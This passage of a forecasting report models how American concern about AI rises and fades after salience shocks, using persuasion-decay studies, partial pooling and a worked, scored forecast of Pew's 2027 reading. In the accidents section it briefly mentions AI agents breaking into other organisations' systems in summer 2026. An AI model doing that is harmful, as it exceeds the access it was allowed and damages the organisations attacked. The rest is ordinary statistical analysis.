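Nobody could use the first four polls to tell the explanations apart, even with perfect samples. An extra poll halfway between two shocks would help, because under the second explanation concern would have dipped to about 48.5% by then. But if the shocks were monthly and only about 0.7 points each, concern would never fall below 51.3%, and no ordinary poll could detect the difference.

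This is an identification problem that larger samples don't solve, because different values of r and H fit the same data. American concern about AI since 2023 could be either kind of plateau. The best test would be a quiet year, confirmed by counts of news coverage. If concern held at 52% while coverage stayed low, the change would probably be lasting.

The pace of events also matters under the second explanation. If equal shocks of a points arrive every T months and nothing lasts, concern just after each shock settles at this height above the baseline:

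a ÷ (1 − 2^(−T/H))

With 6-point shocks once a year and a half-life of a year, the plateau is 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 points. If the shocks came every six months instead, it would be about 20 points. The public would seem to grow steadily more worried until it reached the new plateau, even though each event had the same temporary effect as before. The formula assumes that the tenth shock affects people as much as the first, but Zucker's argument about familiar issues gives reason to doubt this.

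The effects of campaign advertising last only through repetition. Hill and colleagues concluded that short-lived effects can be "held in place by a long-term flow of communication". They estimated that when one candidate kept a steady advertising advantage for six weeks of a presidential campaign, ads from the final week added about 2 points of support, about as much as ads from the previous five weeks combined.

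### Shares near 0% or 100%

A model that adds percentage points after each event can predict shares above 100%. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 80% of Americans said they were concerned about AI. Two rises of 14 points, the size of the one Pew measured in 2023, would take that to 108%.

The usual solution is to fit the equation on the logit scale, which replaces a share p (written as a fraction) with the logarithm of its odds:

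logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

On the logit scale, a share of 50% becomes 0, and shares near 0% or 100% become large negative or positive numbers. The forecaster converts each reading to logits, fits b, g and A in these units, and converts the predictions back to shares with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit)).

On the logit scale, the rise in Pew's measure from 38% to 52% is a move from −0.49 to 0.08, or 0.57 units. Adding 0.57 to the logit of 80%, which is 1.39, gives 1.96, or about 88%. The same shock therefore adds 14 points to a measure that starts at 38% and 8 points to one that starts at 80%. Between about 30% and 70%, logits and percentage points give similar answers, and percentage points are easier to explain.

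The scale also affects the retained share. On the logit scale, the retained share of British support for GM food in 2010 is 0.52, almost the same as before. For Greece it is 1.68 instead of 1.39, because a fall from 21% to 10% is large relative to the support that was left. The logit scale treats equal proportional changes in odds as equal changes in opinion. This assumption is convenient, but the last few supporters of a technology could be harder or easier to move than it implies.

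### How fast persuasion fades

The most detailed estimates of decay come from studies of campaign advertising. Hill and colleagues matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 American presidential campaign with the ads shown in each person's area. The effect on voting preference had a half-life of about four days, although 5% to 10% of it lasted for six weeks. The half-life was about three days in the 2012 presidential election and one to two days in the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House.

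When one candidate ran two ads a day per viewer to the opponent's one, the candidate gained about 2.5 points that day in the 2006 races and 0.5 points in the 2000 presidential race. The larger gain faded faster, so a big first jump is not evidence that r is high.

These half-lives depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Fitted to the same data from 2000, a power curve, which drops steeply and then flattens, gave a half-life of 2 days, while an exponential curve without a lasting part gave 11. The paper is also not fully consistent, because on one of its two best-fitting curves 80% of the effect was gone after three days, which is incompatible with a half-life of four days. The Monkey Cage (2015) reported even faster decay in 2012, with most of the effect gone after 24 hours.

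An experiment that randomised television advertising during Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 campaign supports the general finding. According to Washington Monthly, each 1,000 rating points, enough for the average viewer to see an ad ten times, raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points that week. A week later the effect was −0.17 points, so the retained share was about zero. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, also reports that the effect vanished within a week of the campaign's end.

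The effects of news about real events seem to last longer. Hill and colleagues cite two studies of American casualties in Iraq. One found that reports of deaths reduced support for the war for about 30 days. Hill and colleagues read a half-life of about 30 days from a graph in the other.

The effects of arguments that people read or discuss at length can last even longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, randomly assigned 3,571 people to read one of five opinion articles or none. About half of the effect remained after 10 days, and it declined little more by day 30. *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* lists ten corrections, none of which changes a conclusion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a chatbot conversation remained after a month.

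The longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), measured the attitudes of 2,782 people in Britain again 5 to 10 months after a conversation about a political issue. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human persuader from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

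The last column of the table shows the half-life that each result would imply if nothing lasted (r = 0).

| Exposure | Time since | Effect remaining | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion article (Coppock and colleagues) | 10 days | About 50% | 10 days |
| Opinion article (Coppock and colleagues) | 30 days | About 50% | 30 days |
| AI conversation (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
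| AI conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 10 months (median) | 14% | 3.5 months |

The implied half-life grows with the length of the follow-up, even within the experiment on opinion articles. This should happen if part of the effect lasts, but not if the whole effect halves at a steady rate. For the articles, r of about 0.5 and a half-life of three days or less would fit both follow-ups. For AI conversations, r of 0.14 and a half-life of about 17 days would fit both results, although they come from different experiments. The lasting part is uncertain, since the 95% range for the 1.9 points is 0.4 to 3.3, or 3% to 26% of the original effect.

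These half-lives are far too short to use directly for a national shock. Three years after the first measured change, the retained share was 0.40 for GM food in Britain, 0.82 in Greece and 1.00 for concern about AI in the United States. The experiments tested a single ad or conversation, whereas a shock brings weeks of coverage, conversations with friends and sometimes new laws or lost jobs. The experiments are more useful as evidence about the shape of the decay, because they suggest a fast decline followed by a long flat tail.

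Bauer and colleagues emphasize cultural memory and object to treating reactions to accidents as mechanical effects that decay. If they are right, no single half-life holds for every country or technology. The equation can still describe each case, but forecasters should expect A, r and H to vary from case to case and should estimate how much.

### Borrowing strength from other cases

With few surveys per case, separate estimates for each one will be erratic. A single average for all of them would ignore real differences, such as the one between Britain and Greece. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each estimate towards the average, and moves uncertain estimates furthest:

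pooled estimate = w × (the case's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (the average of the cases)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the case's own estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true values across cases. A precise estimate is pulled only slightly toward the average, and a case with no data gets the average itself.

The three retained shares above, all measured about three years on, average 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.31. Suppose a new case has a retained share of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.31. Then w, the weight on the new case's own share, is 0.5, and the pooled estimate is 0.52. If surveys four times as large halved the standard error, w would rise to 0.8 and the estimate would fall to 0.39.

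Hackenburg and colleagues used the method to test whether any individual human was more persuasive than AI. After pooling, the highest of 318 estimates for human persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI. Without pooling, 3 of the 318 appeared significantly better than AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 such results if humans and AI were equally persuasive. Pooling corrects for this kind of luck, which also makes the highest of several polls a bad measure of a peak.

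The weak point here is τ, which is hard to estimate from few cases. Even with 56 elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues' model estimated no difference between the debaters, so they used the spread from all the groups of human persuaders instead. Three technology cases are a much weaker basis for an estimate, especially as two of them concern the same technology in the same years. The observed spread of 0.31 also includes sampling error, so the true spread may be smaller.

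Adding one case can change the result considerably. A year after Fukushima, the rise in German environmental concern was no longer detectable. Counting this case as a retained share of zero lowers the average from 0.74 to 0.56 and raises the spread from 0.31 to 0.45. The pooled estimate for the new case then falls from 0.52 to 0.38, although the evidence about the new case hasn't changed. With so few cases, forecasters should try several plausible values of τ and several lists of cases, and widen their range if the answers differ.

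## Writing and scoring a forecast for the next AI capability jump

Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to predict how worried Americans will be about AI after the next capability jump. Pew's main question on AI is a good target because it has kept the same wording since 2022. In June 2026, 52% of adults said they were more concerned than excited. The forecast is for that share in mid-2027, if a capability jump comes first.

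### The resolution rule

A resolution rule sets out in advance how to decide whether a forecast came true. For this forecast it could read:

- **Outcome.** The percentage of all US adults who choose "more concerned than excited" in Pew's published results, with the wording and answer options of June 2026.
- **Date.** The first such survey whose interviews begin between 1 May and 31 August 2027.
- **Condition.** Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, a new AI product or result at least doubles the weekly number of AI stories in five named newspapers, compared with the last quarter of 2026, and keeps it there for two weeks.
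- **Judge.** A named person with no stake in the forecast decides whether the product or result caused the surge and did something most people thought AI could not do.
- **Cancellation.** The forecast is void if there is no jump, or if Pew drops or rewords the question.

*What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, is a useful model for writing a forecast. It concerns a YouGov poll in late 2026. Its resolution rule gives the formula, settles which bracket a borderline result falls in, names a judge, and voids the question if YouGov runs no comparable poll in time. But the rule accepts two different wordings of the poll question, and the difference between their results could be larger than a year's change in opinion.

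### Has opinion moved since June?

The no-change forecast is 52%. Pew's readings since 2021 have changed by +1, +14, −1, −1 and +2 points. Without the 14-point jump, the typical change is 1.3 points, little more than sampling error would produce if opinion never moved.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 give little reason to choose a different starting point. Responses to Quinnipiac's question about harm were flat between March and September, although YouGov described concern as rising quickly. In October, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). That question offered no middle answer, so the 57% does not show a rise from Pew's 52%.

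In May, 71% told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. Labow reported that 64% thought it was developing too quickly in late September, after the summer's incidents. Concern was already high before the incidents, so the September figure isn't evidence that they raised it. The figures don't show that concern fell either, because the two pollsters' methods differ.

### Which past cases resemble AI

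The forecaster next needs a reference class, a set of past cases that supplies a starting estimate. None of the earlier technologies closely matches AI.

| Case | Like AI | Unlike AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | One event can suggest that nobody is in control | Few people use a reactor directly, and years pass between major accidents |
| Recombinant DNA | The scientists doing the work gave the first warnings | The public had no product to try |
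| GM food | Companies brought it to market before most people had a firm opinion | Shoppers saw no benefit, and many ate it without knowing |
| Mobile phone radiation | People use phones every day, and new networks restarted the debate | The feared harm was to health rather than work |
| Social media | People use it directly, scandals recur, and insiders have spoken out | Losing jobs was not a central fear |

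Social media looks like the closest precedent for AI, but no earlier case combined repeated releases, direct use, fear for jobs and warnings from the developers. Repeated releases can renew concern before it fades, but they can also make the next release less surprising. Direct use lets people judge AI for themselves, yet Americans' use of AI and their expectations of harm have risen together. Fear for jobs may last longer than fear of an accident because people are reminded of it whenever they look for work. Developers' warnings are hard to dismiss as uninformed, although people may discount them after hearing them many times.

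The forecaster can estimate a rough frequency by counting how often similar series moved by 10 points or more between consecutive readings. Pew's AI question did so in one of five changes, Gallup's ratings of the internet industry in two of nine, and German worry about mobile phone radiation in none of four. That makes 3 in 18, or 17%. Most of those intervals contained no capability jump, so the figure might need to be higher in a forecast that assumes one. But some of this movement had little to do with technology, since nearly half of each fall in the internet industry's ratings matched a fall across other industries.

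Large rises in concern about AI still happened after 2023 in two other countries. The Office for National Statistics (2026) found that the share of adults in Britain who saw more risks than benefits in AI was 26% in November 2023, 25% in August 2024 and 38% in June 2026. In Australia, the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

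Over roughly the same two years, Pew's figure went from 51% to 52%. American opinion may have shifted earlier than British and Australian opinion, or the questions may measure different things. In both Britain and Australia, about two years passed between surveys, so either rise could have been gradual.

### The error of studying only controversies

Nuclear power, GM food and social media are well-known cases partly because people kept arguing about them. A forecaster who studies only such cases will overestimate how often concern lasts.

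In an invented example, 20 technologies each have a salience shock, and concern lasts in 4 of them. All 4 become famous controversies, but only 2 of the other 16 do. Someone who looked only at the famous cases would estimate that concern lasts 67% of the time (4 of 6), when the true rate is 20% (4 of 20).

The list is missing technologies that drew a burst of attention and then stopped worrying people. Pollsters may never have asked about them twice. Adding a technology that never had a salience shock would not fill this gap, because it can't show what follows one. Nanotechnology may be such a case, since most Americans had heard little about it.

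The same error affects the choice of AI events. ChatGPT comes to mind because concern rose after it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from 2% to 24%. Forecasters who answered a survey after the announcement were generally more bullish about AI progress than those who answered before it, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). But Pew's figure for public concern barely changed, from 51% in 2024 to 50% in June 2025. Most people probably never heard of o3, so it may not count as a capability jump for the public. A forecaster should decide that from news coverage before looking at the polls. The British and Australian rises need the same caution, because a survey that finds a 13-point rise is easier to come across than one that finds no change.

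### How large another step could be

A repeat of the 14-point rise would take the share who are mainly concerned from 52% to 66%, but fewer people are left to persuade. About a third of the 2023 rise matched a fall in the mainly excited group, which McClain and Park reported was down to 9% by June 2026. Even if that whole group became mainly concerned, the share would only reach 61%. Further rises must come mostly from the 37% who are equally concerned and excited, and they may be harder to move because they have kept their mixed view through more than three years of news about AI.

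One way to allow for this is to measure each past rise as a share of the people who were not yet concerned. The American rise of 2023 was 14 points out of a possible 62 (23%), the British rise was 13 out of 75 (17%), and the Australian rise was 12 out of 48 (25%). Applying these percentages to the 48% of Americans who were not mainly concerned in June 2026 gives rises of 11, 8 and 12 points, which would bring the share who are mainly concerned to between 60% and 64%. The forecast below uses 63%, the figure from the American case.

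### The median and the 80% interval

The forecast combines two scenarios. Every number in the first three rows of the table is a judgement, some of them guided by past changes.

| | Small change | Step like 2023's |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 85% | 15% |
| Centre | 53% | 63% |
| Standard deviation of the real result | 2 points | 3 points |
| Standard deviation with sampling error | 2.4 points | 3.3 points |

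The 15% weight is slightly below the 17% from past series. A capability jump should make a step more likely, but familiarity with AI releases should make one less likely, and there is little evidence for either adjustment. The small-change scenario is centred one point above 52% because a capability jump seems more likely to raise concern than to lower it.

Pew's margin of error of 1.8 points implies a standard error of about 0.9. The 2026 and 2027 readings each have this error, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.9² + 0.9²), or 1.3 points. Combining this with the uncertainty about the real change gives √(2² + 1.3²) = 2.4 points for a small change and √(3² + 1.3²) = 3.3 points for a step.

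If each scenario follows a bell curve, the probability that Pew's result is x or lower is:

0.85 × Φ((x − 53) ÷ 2.4) + 0.15 × Φ((x − 63) ÷ 3.3)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. The formula gives 10% at x = 50.1, 50% at x = 53.5 and 90% at x = 61.6. Rounded to whole numbers, the forecast is a median of 54% and an 80% interval from 50% to 62%. The chance that Pew will report 60% or more is about 13%.

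Changing the weight on a step affects the top of the interval much more than the median:

| Weight on a step | Median | 80% interval | Chance of 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 50–57% | 5% |
| 15% | 54% | 50–62% | 13% |
| 30% | 54% | 50–64% | 26% |
| 50% | 57% | 51–66% | 43% |

Two forecasters can therefore give the same median even if one thinks a step is twice as likely as the other does. The upper limit of an 80% interval moves most when the probability of a step is between 5% and 15%, because the interval leaves out the highest 10% of outcomes. At 5%, nearly the whole step scenario falls within that excluded 10%.

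The calculation gives a chance of less than 1% of a large fall, with Pew reporting 46% or lower. That is probably too low, since Gallup's measure of perceived harm fell nine points between 2023 and 2025. A cautious forecaster could add a third scenario for a fall and give it a probability of a few percent.

### Impressive results, accidents and job losses

The weight on a step should also depend on what people see the new system do. An impressive scientific result may barely raise concern. In ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 57% of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research, a far higher share than for any other field. CBS News found optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs. A weight of 5% would be reasonable for a new treatment or a mathematical proof. A product that millions of people could try would justify at least 15%, because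 the one large rise in Pew's series followed the release of such a product.

Accidents vary widely in their effect on opinion. The median fall in support for nuclear power was equivalent to 9 points after Three Mile Island and 28 after Chernobyl, but expectations of harm in daily life did not rise after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in summer 2026. Those attacks did not give most people a reason to fear for their own safety. If a jump came with an accident that killed many people, the nuclear cases would be a better guide than any AI series, because nobody has comparable data for AI, and giving them a weight of 50% would not be extreme.

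The best recent evidence is on job losses. Gallup (2026) found that the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026, the largest increase of any age group. But in YouGov's May poll, young adults were more likely than older Americans to expect AI to bring economic gains for everyone, so they seem to fear for their own jobs more than they doubt that AI is useful.

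Pew's national figure has responded much less. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71%, but the share who were mainly concerned rose by only one point. Layoffs also tend to build up over months, so their effect may look more like continued growth in concern than a step. A capability jump that companies immediately cited as a reason for large layoffs might deserve a weight of 30%. That forecast would have a median of 54% and an interval of 50% to 64%, differing from the main one only in its upper limit.

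### Back-testing the methods

A back-test applies a forecasting method to the past, using only what people knew at the time. The table does this for Pew's series.

| Made in | Method | Survey predicted | Forecast | Actual | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | No change | August 2023 | 38% | 52% | 14 |
| August 2023 | No change | 2024 | 52% | 51% | 1 |
| August 2023 | Repeat the last change | 2024 | 66% | 51% | 15 |
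| August 2023 | No change | June 2026 | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| August 2023 | Fading, half-life of one year | June 2026 | 40% | 52% | 12 |

In the fading forecast, the whole 14-point rise is temporary and halves every 12 months. After 34 months, about 2 points remain above the old level of 38% (14 × 2^(−34/12) ≈ 2). If the forecaster had expected half the rise to last, the forecast would have been 46%, still 6 points too low.

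Forecasting no change was the best method after the step but a very bad one before it. Its average miss over the five surveys is 3.8 points, but a single survey accounts for 14 of the 19 points missed in total. A no-change forecast for Britain made in August 2024 would have missed by 13 points. The method does well in most years, but it can't be used to predict when it will fail, which is why a forecast should include a step scenario even when its weight is low.

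The same test can be applied to the two-scenario method. A forecaster in December 2022 had no earlier AI step to use, but could have used the 14-point fall in support for nuclear power after Fukushima. With the weights and spreads above, the 80% interval for August 2023 would have been about 36% to 51%, just missing the actual 52%. The other four readings fall inside the intervals the method would have given. Four out of five matches the 80% target, but five surveys are far too few to confirm that the method is well calibrated, and anyone choosing the spreads today already knows the results.

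### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is for events that either happen or don't. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* gives a real example. In December 2025, the market put a 33% chance on Gallup finding that at least 13% of Americans thought AI did more good than harm. Gallup found 9%, so the score is:

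(0.33 − 0)² = 0.109

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 whatever happened. The market did better than that, but one result can't show whether 33% was a sensible probability. The previous reading was 12%, and sampling error alone could have raised the next one by a point. The resolution rule was also flawed. The question was whether the share would be higher than in 2024, but the threshold was set at 13%, the 2024 figure, so a result of exactly 13% would have been open to dispute.

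The quantile score judges a forecast made of a median and an interval. For each quantile, such as the 10th percentile, the forecaster takes the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If the outcome is higher than the forecast, the distance is multiplied by the quantile's level (0.1 for the 10th percentile). If it is lower, the multiplier is 1 minus that level. Suppose that Pew finds 55% in 2027. The forecast of 50%, 54% and 62% then scores:

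(55 − 50) × 0.1 + (55 − 54) × 0.5 + (62 − 55) × 0.1 = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.7

The fairest comparison is with a no-change forecast that allows only for sampling error, with a median of 52% and an interval from 50% to 54%. Lower scores are better.

| Pew's result | Two-scenario forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 55% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 63% | 6.7 | 14.9 |

The wider forecast scores worse than the narrower one in a year without a step, which is the most common outcome in Pew's series. It makes up the difference only in the rare year with a step, so a fair comparison of the methods needs many forecasts, preferably for several countries and questions.

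The forecaster should also write down a forecast for the case without a jump. The medians of the two forecasts might differ by only one percentage point, which would be too small a difference for Pew's next survey to detect. A reading of 63% also would not prove that the jump caused the rise.

### How published forecasts have fared

Most published forecasts are about salience, measured by the share of Americans who name computers or technology when Gallup asks each month what the country's most important problem is. This share is also the only measure that has several forecasts and a known result.

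AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, asked people between November 2024 and January 2025 to predict the figure for the end of 2025. The median forecast of its 421 respondents was 2%, and the result was 0.625%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus came closer, estimating 1.15%, according to Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. Ten people connected with a Harvard student AI safety team forecast 1.24% in February 2025, also on Metaculus.

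| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Estimate | Miss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change from September–December 2024 | 0.38% | 0.2 |
| Metaculus | 1.15% | 0.5 |
| Harvard group | 1.24% | 0.6 |
| AI Digest survey | 2% | 1.4 |

All three groups did worse than the no-change forecast. Manifold's traders spread their bets more widely. In the market *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, they gave an 18% chance to the bracket that contained the result and a 34% chance to a figure above 2%.

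The result is less precise than it looks because Gallup rounds to whole percentages and prints an asterisk for anything under half a percent. If each asterisk counts as 0.25%, the four-month average of 0.625% could come from two readings of 1% and two asterisks, and the earlier 0.38% from one reading of 1%, two asterisks and a zero. A handful of respondents could therefore account for the whole apparent rise.

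The survey's respondents were not typical of the public, since most had some experience in AI and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would have extremely bad results. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and safety fears to attract attention. People who think about a danger every day may overestimate how soon others will. Epoch AI also suspects that many respondents simply picked a round number such as 1% or 2%, which makes a large difference when the share is so small. Although respondents overestimated how much the public would talk about AI as a national problem, they underestimated how much customers would spend on it. They expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

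AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a survey that includes public opinion. Its questions are still open, as are the 2026 forecasts of Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey. Cotra's median for Gallup's technology figure in December 2026 is 2%, with a 20th percentile of 1% and an 80th of 7%. Gallup recorded 1% in both August and September, equal to her 20th percentile. With asterisks treated as before, the four months to September average 0.625%, the same as the figure for the end of 2025.

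Cotra also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by 4 points, with a range from −10 to +8. Cotra started from a poll by David Shor in which optimists led by about 4 points and 24% of people were unsure. In YouGov's May poll, pessimists outnumbered optimists by about two to one. That suggests the forecast was too high, but only a poll with methods similar to Shor's can show whether it was.

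Manifold's traders expected opinion of AI to be more negative in YouGov's late-2026 poll than in the baseline survey of August 2025. In that survey, 25% of adult citizens thought AI's benefits to society outweighed its drawbacks and 36% thought the opposite, a net score of −11. In April 2026, the traders' bets implied a median score of about −14 for the later poll, with a 34% chance of a score below −20.

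In some longer-range forecasts, AI becomes a far more prominent public concern. Two Metaculus estimates of the share of Americans who will name AI or technology as the top problem in January 2028 are 11.7% (*What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*) and 19.3% (Metaculus, 2025). Either would require the September 2026 figure of 1% to rise more than tenfold in 16 months. Manifold traders gave a 66% chance that AI would be among voters' five most important issues before the 2028 election. They gave a 67% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion on Gallup's top-problem question, which is a much easier test because technology and abortion were already tied in September 2026.

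Expert panels have paid less attention to public opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, but the recent rounds listed in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research.
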